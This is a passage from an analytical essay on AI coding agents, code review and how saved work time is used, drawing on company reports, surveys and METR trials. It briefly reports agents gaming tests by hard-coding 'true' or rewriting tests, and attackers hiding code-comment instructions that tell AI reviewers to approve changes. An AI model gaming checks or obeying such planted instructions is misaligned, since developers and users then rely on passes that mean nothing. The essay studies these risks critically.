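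Monperrus also doubts that people were ever very good at finding faults by reviewing code. Earlier studies found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements, and seldom catch deep errors in logic. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the whole file, the tests and each function's history, then run the code. If agents did the reviewing, developers would spend their time stating precisely what the software should do and judging the results. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

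The paper's argument is based on earlier research, with no new data. Two of the studies it relies on most for evidence about the quality of AI review date from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. Today's AI reviewers are surely better than the ones in those studies, but we can't tell from the studies how much better.

### How an AI review works

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a cautious version of AI review, which the company sells to business customers and runs on nearly all its own pull requests. Code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year, and reviewers were skimming many pull requests instead of reading them carefully.

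When someone opens a pull request, the system has a team of agents look for bugs in parallel. The agents then try to verify each suspected bug to weed out false alarms, and they rank the rest by severity. The author and reviewers see one summary comment, plus notes on the lines where the bugs are. Large or complex changes get more agents and a closer read. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, and a person still decides whether to approve the change.

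On pull requests of more than 1,000 lines, the system found something in 84% of cases and reported an average of 7.5 issues. On those under 50 lines, it found something in 31% of cases and reported an average of 0.5. It once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. This suggests that the system raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many faults the system missed. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each change could have an equally low error rate. To estimate the misses, Anthropic would have to plant known faults in the code or trace later failures back to changes the system had passed, and it gives no figures from either method.

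Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure evidently includes comments written by AI, so human comments could have risen or fallen. It therefore can't be compared directly with the decline that He and colleagues found at the company they studied, because they counted only comments written by people.

An AI review generally costs $15 to $25. For the team with 80 changes a week, that is $1,200 to $2,000 a week, far less than the cost of 80 hours of a programmer's time. But the team saves those hours only if people read less. If a colleague still spends an hour on each change before approving it, the team gets a second check but saves no time. Anthropic presents the product as a way to help human reviewers keep up, but a busy reviewer could equally treat a clean report as a reason to approve a change without reading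 it.

### Software that nobody reads

StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone much further. Its chief technology officer describes the approach in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). A team of three set out in July 2025 to write no code by hand, and its rules now include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". StrongDM reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole.

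At first the team relied on ordinary tests, but the agents cheated. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true", and it can rewrite a test that sits alongside the code. So the team switched to scenarios, which describe something a user would do from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the code. A language model judges how each run went, and the team tracks what share of runs would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Docs.

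Keeping the scenarios away from the code is a sensible guard against cheating, but people still have to think of the right scenarios, and the judge is a language model that can be wrong. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement. That is $250,000 per engineer over 250 working days, so StrongDM is partly replacing reviewers' hours with spending on computing.

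*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. The agent that writes a change reviews it, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work.

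These figures work out to about 670 lines per pull request. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had more than 2,300 lines a day to read. Even at ten lines a minute, that would take almost four hours.

Instead, the engineers put much of their effort into the rules, checks and documents around the code. They set strict limits on which parts of the program may depend on which, and automated checks enforce them. They also keep design documents, plans and logs of decisions in the project's files, because agents can't use information that exists only in a chat or in people's heads. A separate agent looks for documents that no longer match the code. This seems to be better record-keeping than many human teams manage, although the engineers organized the project mainly so that agents could understand it.

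The approach also caused problems. Agents copied poor patterns already in the code, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. Agents now do most of the cleanup, in changes that a person can usually review in under a minute. Lopopolo defends merging quickly because mistakes are easy to fix and waiting holds up work. That is plausible for a product used by OpenAI's own staff and some outside testers, but a leak of customers' medical records is hard to fix. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the results would carry over to projects without similar preparation, and doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

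### Rules that still require a person

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* rejects StrongDM's approach. OWASP, a nonprofit whose security advice many software companies follow, tells developers not to "deploy AI-generated code that no human has reviewed and approved" or treat an AI's approval as a substitute for a person's. The cheat sheet says every change needs a human owner, whose approval should mean they have reviewed and understood the change.

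In August 2026, members of Debian, a free operating system maintained largely by volunteers, voted on eight proposals about AI, including a ban on AI-assisted contributions. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, Debian expects contributors to "understand, review, test" and where necessary modify AI output before submitting it, and blindly uploading that output goes against the project's practices. Voters preferred this text to the ban by 287 to 115.

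Newman and colleagues describe the OWASP and Debian guidelines as requiring human review of all pull requests, but under both, the person who set the agent to work can be the only one who reviews and approves most changes. OWASP asks for specific reviewers only for sensitive files, and Debian's resolution doesn't require a second reviewer. Defra, the British environment ministry, is stricter. In its guidance, it calls human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer wherever security is critical.

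A rule requiring human review doesn't give people time to do it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that Debian's answer to the risks of AI depends on human review, which teams tend to drop first as the volume of code grows. Monperrus would say that such a rule leads people to sign what they haven't read.

The rules are also meant to ensure that someone is responsible. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. A court could hold a company liable for a faulty product even if no employee had read the code. But an owner who has never looked at the code is poorly placed to prevent the harm or explain it afterwards.

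### How well AI reviewers find faults

Most of the independent evidence concerns what AI reviewers comment on and how developers react, which is easier to measure than how many faults they catch. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked questions to understand the change. These questions made up 31% of their comments on code written by people and 17% on code written by agents.

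Reviewers can attach a replacement for the lines they criticize. Developers adopted 56.5% of the replacements that people suggested and 16.6% of those that AI suggested, but the AI reviewers made far more suggestions.

| | Suggestions | Share adopted | Number adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suggestions, from people | 25,673 | 56.5% | about 14,500 |
| All suggestions, from AI | 88,011 | 16.6% | about 14,600 |
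| Fixes for defects, from people | 616 | 53.7% | about 330 |
| Fixes for defects, from AI | 33,019 | 16.7% | about 5,500 |

AI reviewers therefore contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, and many more fixes for defects. People may often describe a bug without writing the fix, so the real gap in bugs found is probably smaller. Developers also had to deal with more than 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt. The AI suggestions they did adopt made the code longer and more complex than people's suggestions did, which leaves more to understand later.

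A low adoption rate doesn't show that the unadopted suggestions were wrong. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment, and a machine is easier to ignore than a colleague waiting for a reply. There are also now better AI reviewers than the ones in the study.

More recently, Newman and colleagues surveyed developers in July and August 2026. Of those who answered, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that comments were inaccurate that often. Yet 78% thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviewing, and only 4% thought it had made it worse. Using AI was not linked to less trouble keeping up. The opinions about quality are consistent if AI and human reviewers each catch some faults that the other would miss. In that case, AI would be valuable as an assistant to human reviewers,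 but replacing them with it would be risky.

Benchmarks estimate the accuracy of AI reviewers directly, but their results vary widely. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites two. In one, from early 2026, about 49% of the findings from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, counted as correct. In the other, CodeRabbit caught 44% of the bugs, while its competitor Greptile caught 82% but raised more false alarms. Osmani, a software engineer who uses such tools on open-source projects, advises teams to measure them on their own code.

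### Whether writer and reviewer miss the same things

An AI reviewer may overlook the mistakes that an AI writer tends to make. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about the future of review. One developer thought that using AI to both write and review code wouldn't work because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

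How much this matters depends on how closely the reviewers' misses are related. Suppose agents introduce 100 faults and each AI reviewer catches 80 of them. If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 16 of the remaining 20, and 4 faults get through. If it misses the same faults, all 20 get through, however many copies of the reviewer the team runs.

The usual reply is to combine different models. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in, and training reviewers to say when they are unsure. Most projects don't seem to combine models yet. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests written by an AI agent and reviewed by an AI. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 84% of them, and a different product reviewed it in only 18%,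 including some that had both kinds of review. Even different products can run on the same underlying model.

AI reviewers showed no sign of being more lenient with code written by their own product. Of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code, three left more comments per pull request on their own work, though a minority of heavily commented pull requests accounted for most of the difference. But the number of comments doesn't measure whether a reviewer found the important faults.

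Osmani describes a trial in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places, 93.4% of which were flagged by only one of the four. Osmani takes this as a reason to run at least two different tools on important code, which seems right. The low overlap is also a little alarming, because if the four were equally good and worked independently, each flagged only about 4% of the places worth flagging, and all four together about a sixth. The true share could be much higher, because overlap is also lower when tools specialize in different faults or raise false alarms. But the trial gives no reason to think that the four found nearly everything.

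Running the software is a better safeguard than having more reviewers read the code. If the software crashes in a test scenario, the crash reveals a fault regardless of which model wrote the code or what another model thought of it. StrongDM's method has this strength, but only for scenarios somebody has thought of. OWASP warns against letting one agent write both the code and its tests, since the tests may confirm the agent's mistake.

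An attacker can also make AI review fail by hiding instructions in a code comment that tell any AI reading them to approve the change. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this problem and that it doesn't arise with human reviewers. OWASP advises giving review agents as few permissions as possible, which limits the damage but doesn't stop a deceived agent from passing bad code. If a person also has to approve the change, the attacker has to get past both the agent and the person.

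### Whether anyone wanted the change, and who understands it

Code can pass every check and still do something nobody wanted. A human reviewer in Zhong and colleagues' data asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Testing whether the program still runs without it would not have shown why. Osmani thinks people should keep judging whether a change is wanted, partly because AI reviewers rarely notice a requirement that nobody wrote down.

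Supporters of AI review reply that people should make this judgment before the agent starts. Monperrus says that architecture is better settled in design documents and dedicated design reviews than in line-by-line comments, which seldom addressed it. Osmani cites Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reviewing code, but he writes detailed plans for the agents and has an automated check that every change must pass.

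This works only for what the plan covers. In the earlier example of the payment system, a two-second pause stopped the system from billing some customers twice. If the team has written a scenario in which a payment fails and the customer must be charged only once, a machine can catch an agent that deletes the pause. If only one engineer remembers the reason for the pause, the agent reviewer has nothing to check the deletion against, and only that engineer might object. Chen has no colleagues with that kind of knowledge and, as Osmani notes, no decade-old system to maintain.

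Reviewers also learn from the changes they read, and a team that stops reviewing would lose that learning. Monperrus replies that an agent can explain any change on demand, and more fully than a busy colleague would. This would help someone who knows what to ask, but reviewers often learn about changes they would never have thought to ask about, because those changes landed in their queue. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which people pick up unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Both would take up some of the time saved on review.

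The case for this view depends on evidence that faults stay rare when people stop reading the code. The total number of faults matters as well as the rate. If AI review halves the number of faults per change while the team goes from 10 changes a week to 80, users will run into four times as many faults. StrongDM and OpenAI have described how they work in some detail, but their accounts don't cover how often faults reach users.

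Supporters of AI review also have to show that someone can still explain the system. A company could check this by picking a recent change and asking a team member to explain, without help from an AI, what it does, why the team wanted it and what removing it might break. Low fault counts aren't enough to show this, because software can run well for months after the last person who understood it has left.

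## The view that workers keep the saved time, or that little was saved

The choice between output and review matters less if there are few hours to spend on either. Some economists think workers keep much of the saved time as breaks or a slower pace. AI may also have saved little time overall, because people spend the time they gain checking and correcting its work. Both ideas have decent evidence, but most of it concerns tools much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

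### Slack in South Korea

For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. Respondents picked out their main tasks and, for each one, estimated how generative AI had changed their weekly hours and their current output if their previous output was 100.

Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%. About half saved roughly nothing, while a few saved more than 20%. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. If people had turned saved time into output, those who saved the most should have reported the largest increases. Slack rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as slack.

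Suh and Oh explain this with a standard idea from labor economics. A tool that makes people more productive gives them a reason to work more, because they can earn more per hour (the substitution effect). It also lets them earn the same income with less effort, and they may prefer to take the gain as leisure (the income effect). They argue that the income effect is stronger for salaried workers with fixed output quotas. An analyst who must write five reports a week, and would earn nothing extra for a sixth, has little reason to write it. If AI saves her two hours, she can work more slowly that week.

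This argument depends mostly on the quota. If the manager paid her per report, or raised the quota to eight, she would probably spend the two hours writing more reports. Suh and Oh assume that fixed quotas are common, but they don't compare workers who have them with workers who don't.

Slack also seems too small to account for most of the saved time. For someone who is at work for 40 hours a week and actively working for 36, a saving of 3.8% of active time is about 82 minutes. Slack of 1.3% of the time at work is about 31 minutes, less than half of the saving.

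The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at estimating how AI has changed their hours or output, and random errors in either answer pull a correlation toward zero. But the errors would have to be enormous to explain the result on their own. If the true correlation were 0.5 and only 30% of the variation in each set of answers reflected real differences, the measured correlation should still have been about 0.15.

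The design of the questions may matter more. Someone who put the saved time back into the same task might report higher output but unchanged hours, and so be counted as saving no time. If they moved the time to a different task instead, they could report a saving but no extra output on the task where AI helped. In both cases the worker would have used the time to produce more, but their answers would weaken the correlation.

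### What Danish workers did with the time

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers what they had done with the time they saved. Their late-2024 survey covers about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The percentages in the last four rows are shares of the chatbot users who reported saving time, and they could give more than one answer.

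| | All 11 occupations | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved, as a share of working hours | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Did other tasks | 85% | 84% |
| Spent more time on the same task | 29% | 37% |
| Took more breaks | 7% | 8% |
| Took more leisure | 6% | 8% |

These answers fit poorly with the idea that workers mainly keep the saved time. They show how many people did each thing, not for how long, so someone who spent ten minutes on another task and an hour on a break could be counted the same way as someone who never stopped working. Respondents may also have been reluctant to admit to longer breaks in a survey run with the national statistics office. But many of them would have had to hide those breaks for a majority to show up as 7%.

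The Danish answers may also help explain the Korean ones. If most Korean workers moved their saved time to other tasks too, Suh and Oh would have found little extra output on the tasks where AI saved time, even if workers took none of that time as slack.

Humlum and Vestergaard also linked the survey to administrative records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect of chatbot use on recorded hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 2%. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.75 extra hours a week that Jiang and colleagues estimated for exposed occupations in the United States, since 2% of a 40-hour week is only 48 minutes. But official records can miss both unpaid evening work and long lunch breaks.

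"Other tasks" could include review. Between about 8% and 17% of chatbot users, depending on whether their employer promoted AI, had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. Oversight made up 35% of the new tasks that involved AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard count both checking AI output for errors and teachers trying to detect homework written with AI as oversight. So AI created some checking work, but only for a small minority of users.

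The small size of the saving may matter more than where it went. At 3%, a full-time worker gains about 70 minutes a week, while controlled experiments often find gains above 15%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), gives two reasons for the gap. The experiments concentrated on occupations where chatbots help the most, and many workers lack the favorable conditions of an experiment, such as an employer that invests in making the tools useful.

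### Developers who thought they were faster

Suh and Oh's model includes the time spent prompting the AI and verifying its output, which can exceed the time the AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial by METR, is the best-known evidence that this can happen. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran Claude models from before mid-2025.

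The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The researchers labeled screen recordings of the developers' work. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. But they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a 71-minute task that is about 6 minutes, so review and cleanup alone can't explain the slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers. They were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time too, and that increase may have been a little slack.

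Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from this result. Their developers knew the code extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines, so an AI could add unusually little. The sample was also small. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, allowed results to vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly find that tasks took anywhere from 55% less time to almost three times as long with AI.

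The gap between belief and measurement has held up better. Experts estimating their own speed on familiar code got the direction of the effect wrong. A company that relies on its staff's estimates of the hours AI saves may therefore plan to reinvest time that wasn't saved.

### Faster agents, worse measurements

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. In February 2026 it explained why it didn't trust the results. In the raw data, AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

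Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept more people away. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps the most. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than the raw figures, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of that increase.

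An outside analysis of the same data supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they exaggerate how much. If so, the tasks they kept out of the experiment would have shown larger savings than the ones they submitted.

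A researcher at METR then tried to estimate time savings without asking anyone to give up AI. The data were 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of METR's technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The researcher used a language model to estimate, from summaries of the transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio typically ran more than two agents at once.

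The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample of one person's pull requests, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Suppose an agent cuts 10 hours of work to 2, an apparent saving of 8. If the person would have skipped 4.7 of those 10 hours without AI, they would have worked 5.3 hours, so the agent saved them only 3.3.

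The method can also miss time spent checking. It counted a ten-minute block as work only if the person typed a message to the agent during it. If someone spent 40 minutes reading the agent's code without typing, none of that time would count, so the method could overstate time savings most for the most careful reviewers.

In METR's spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI let them do tasks three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may be more realistic because they know about the earlier trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it.

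METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest experiment, gave everyone the same task, so nobody could choose work that suits the AI. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, with one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the total time saved. The task also suits AI well, since anyone can check a script's speed by running it. But the result suggests that better models are still cutting the human time that some work needs.

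### What survives the agents of late 2026

The claim that AI saves experienced programmers nothing is probably out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In April 2026, METR had already published early evidence that AI could do some weeks-long coding tasks. Cleaning up after an agent that can do weeks of work would take as long as the work itself only if the agent's output were very poor.

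Checking and fixing agents' work still takes up some of the time saved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Someone has to find and fix what falls short, and it may not be the person who saved the time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies and found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after the companies adopted agents. METR's trials timed only the developer who wrote the change, so they would miss any extra time a colleague spent on it.

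Whether workers still keep the time is harder to judge, because the Korean and Danish surveys were mostly about people who saved an hour or two a week with chatbots. A worker can easily keep an hour without anyone noticing, but if an agent saves someone 15 hours, the manager will probably notice and ask for more work. Agents create pauses while they run, but some developers told METR that they worked on something else while they waited, as did the staff Ranganathan and Ye observed. In software companies, slack is therefore probably a smaller share of the time saved than it was. It may last longer in workplaces where the amount of work is fixed, such as an office that handles a set number of applications.

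### Why a reviewer needs slack

Slack is useful for oversight because nobody can predict when something will look wrong, even if it looks like waste to a manager who wants output. Suppose a reviewer with a full day of changes to approve notices that an agent has deleted a two-second pause from the payment system without explanation. Finding out why the pause was there could take 40 minutes. If she has a free half hour, she will probably look into it. Otherwise, she has to keep other people waiting, stay late, or assume that the agent had a good reason.

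Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers' spare time disappears. Suppose a review takes an hour on average, some take much longer than others, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is the average length of a review multiplied by b / (1 − b), where b is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. Changes wait an average of 4 hours if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 hours if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. A reviewer that busy has colleagues pressing for answers all day, and taking a second look at one change delays everyone else in the queue.

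Slack gives workers time for a second look when they need it, but doesn't guarantee that they will take one. Someone who spends the spare half hour on their phone is not overseeing anything, although the rest may help them concentrate on the next review. Suh and Oh suggest that turning saved time into output will take changes such as performance incentives and redesigned jobs. A company that made these changes without setting aside time for checking would give its staff more AI output to oversee while removing the spare time they could have used to check it.

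## Whether human review keeps pace with the added output

If developers were putting their saved time into review, people would review at least as large a share of changes as before, and at least as closely. The most detailed test comes from the company whose chief technology officer asked for twice the output. He and colleagues followed the company for 28 months, from before most of its developers used AI until about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

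### How much of the added output came from AI

In June 2025, a company that has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It put no limit on how much AI the engineers could use. Researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used AI coding tools each month.

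Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, since everyone was under pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, a 1.5-fold increase, while coworkers without AI go from 20 to 24, a 1.2-fold increase. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives an estimated 1.25-fold increase from AI.

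By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further the more they used it, to about 1.5 times by April 2026. The estimate is lower than 2.09 because the comparison removes any increase that reached everyone in the same month. AI may have caused some of that increase. For example, AI reviewers arrived for the whole company at once, and 36 of the 113 developers the researchers treated as non-users had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. The researchers conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

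The lower end of that range is also uncertain. Developers who get more done also build up more AI use, so higher output may be partly causing the higher AI use. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible. Still, the evidence that AI raised output is much better than the evidence on how much.

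Developers met the target mostly by doing more in a day, as expected if saved time goes into more output. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they did not get there by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase, although the share of their activity outside usual hours also rose, from 7% to 11%.

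### Reviewed and unreviewed work both grew

Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever caused it. The company opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, which implies that it had about 1.5 times as many active developers. It also had 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The table starts from 100 pull requests before the increase and applies the shares that He and colleagues report. The last column divides each increase by the growth in active developers.

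| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after | Increase | Increase per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Substantively reviewed by a person | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Reviewed by no person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 | 9 times | 6 times |
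| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 | 14 times | 9 times |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew much faster.

The multiples are approximate because the baselines may not match, though both counts rise under every baseline considered here. He et al. measured the 3.1-fold rise from January to April 2025, but they don't say which month the starting shares of 89% and 39% come from. Among merged pull requests, the substantive share peaked at about 48% before the company set its target. If it was still that high in early 2025, the number of substantive reviews rose only 1.4-fold. The ninefold figure is even more sensitive to its baseline, because that baseline is small. If people had been reviewing 85% of pull requests in early 2025 rather than 89%, the number of unreviewed ones would have increased 6.6-fold.

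Most of the growth in substantive review seems to have come from having more reviewers. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Individual developers were therefore producing twice as many pull requests without doing much more substantive review.

He and colleagues also report that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure is the total number of pull requests, including those no person reviewed, divided by the number of reviewers. The number of human-reviewed pull requests per reviewer rose by about 1.6 times.

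Counting pull requests also understates how much there was to read, because lines changed per developer grew 2.4 times, somewhat faster than pull requests. Combined with the table, this means the company had less than half as many substantive reviews per thousand changed lines as before.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the small mistakes. AI reviewers miss some faults, but a person who no longer has to comment on naming and formatting could be giving the same attention to something else. In the logs, a careful approval without comments looks the same as one given after ten seconds.

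Late in the study, the company deliberately began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. AI reviewed 84% of all pull requests, so it must have reviewed at least half of the 32% that no person reviewed. The company had partly accepted that AI should do the reviewing, but it is unclear how much of the shift away from human review it planned and how much happened because reviewers couldn't keep up.

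When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowed for size, those labeled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. This is evidence against the explanation that reviewers ignored code they knew a machine had written. Review seems to have thinned for all code, including handwritten code.

### Whether more faults got through

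The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. It would probably have risen if less human review had let many more faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same project within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change. Developers did so more often than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, which suggests that they were busier. After allowing for this, the researchers found no significant difference in bug fixes.

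This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it gives some support to the view that human review was catching less than its defenders believe. But both measures could miss a substantial problem.

Developers can revert a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or a clumsy design that will slow the team down next year, doesn't lead to a revert. Less human reading could even lower the revert rate, if some reverts used to happen because a colleague spotted a fault in a recently merged change. Large changes are also harder to undo, so a developer may prefer to patch them.

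The measure of follow-up fixes is crude for a different reason. After about 45% of pull requests, the same author opened a bug fix in the same project within a week. Most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the original change, but He and colleagues couldn't tell because they had no data on which files each one touched. With so many unrelated fixes in the count, a moderate rise in faults would be hard to see. The measure also leaves out fixes by anyone other than the author, such as an on-call engineer.

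Developers may also be doing more repair work. He and colleagues found that developers' use of AI in April 2026 was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, though their model adjusts only roughly for company-wide changes. The extra fixes might address old bugs that nobody previously had time for, which would be a good use of saved hours, or new bugs that AI had introduced. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles, which makes their fixes easier to identify.

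Even if the number of faults per change stayed the same, customers would run into about three times as many faults, because the company merged about three times as many changes.

Data from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, look much worse. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, found that production incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams went from low to high AI use. The revert rate can miss incidents, so this could be true even if reverts stayed flat.

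But the vendor's figures are hard to reconcile. Faros also reports that monthly incidents rose by 58%. For incidents per pull request to more than triple at the same time, the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half, yet Faros reports that output went up. Averaging ratios across very different teams can cause this mismatch, as can calculating the two figures from different groups of teams. Either way, the tripling is a poor guide to how much worse a typical team's software became. The 28% rise in bugs per pull request may be a better guide.

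### Larger changes to review

Pull requests grew in all three sources that recorded their size. The median size at He and colleagues' company rose by 74%, and Faros reports a 51% increase with high AI use. In DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), a podcast about the vendor's quarterly data, Justin Reock of DX says the average pull request among its customers grew from 42 lines to 72, an increase of 71%. Pull requests per developer also rose by about 25%. If both figures apply to the same developers and period, each developer was sending colleagues about 2.1 times as many lines to review.

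Reock suggests two reasons. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and developers have an incentive to bundle work together. Suppose a project takes 45 minutes to build and test each pull request. A developer whose agent has produced five features can submit them separately and wait through five builds, or submit one large pull request and wait once. The single pull request saves the developer time but gives the reviewer five unrelated changes at once. If one is faulty, the team has to either undo all five or separate the faulty change from the rest.

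Brian Houck, also of DX, says the growth in the size of changes scares him a little, because people are more likely to approve a large change without really reading it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of reviewers who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding said they now more often received changes that were too large, while 13% said less often. In the same group, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said less often.

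The same developers reported no clear change in how often a pull request was merged before they could give it the review they wanted. The main change at their company may therefore be that people review less carefully, not that they skip review. Policy could explain the difference from He and colleagues' company, since a company that requires human approval of every change will keep its review coverage near 100% however little time reviewers have.

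Of the developers surveyed, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, 22% said it had become easier, and 42% said they felt pressure more often than before to review faster. These answers rely on memory, and people who feel overloaded may be more likely to fill in a survey about code review, but the results are consistent with the logs from the other company.

### Who does the additional reviewing

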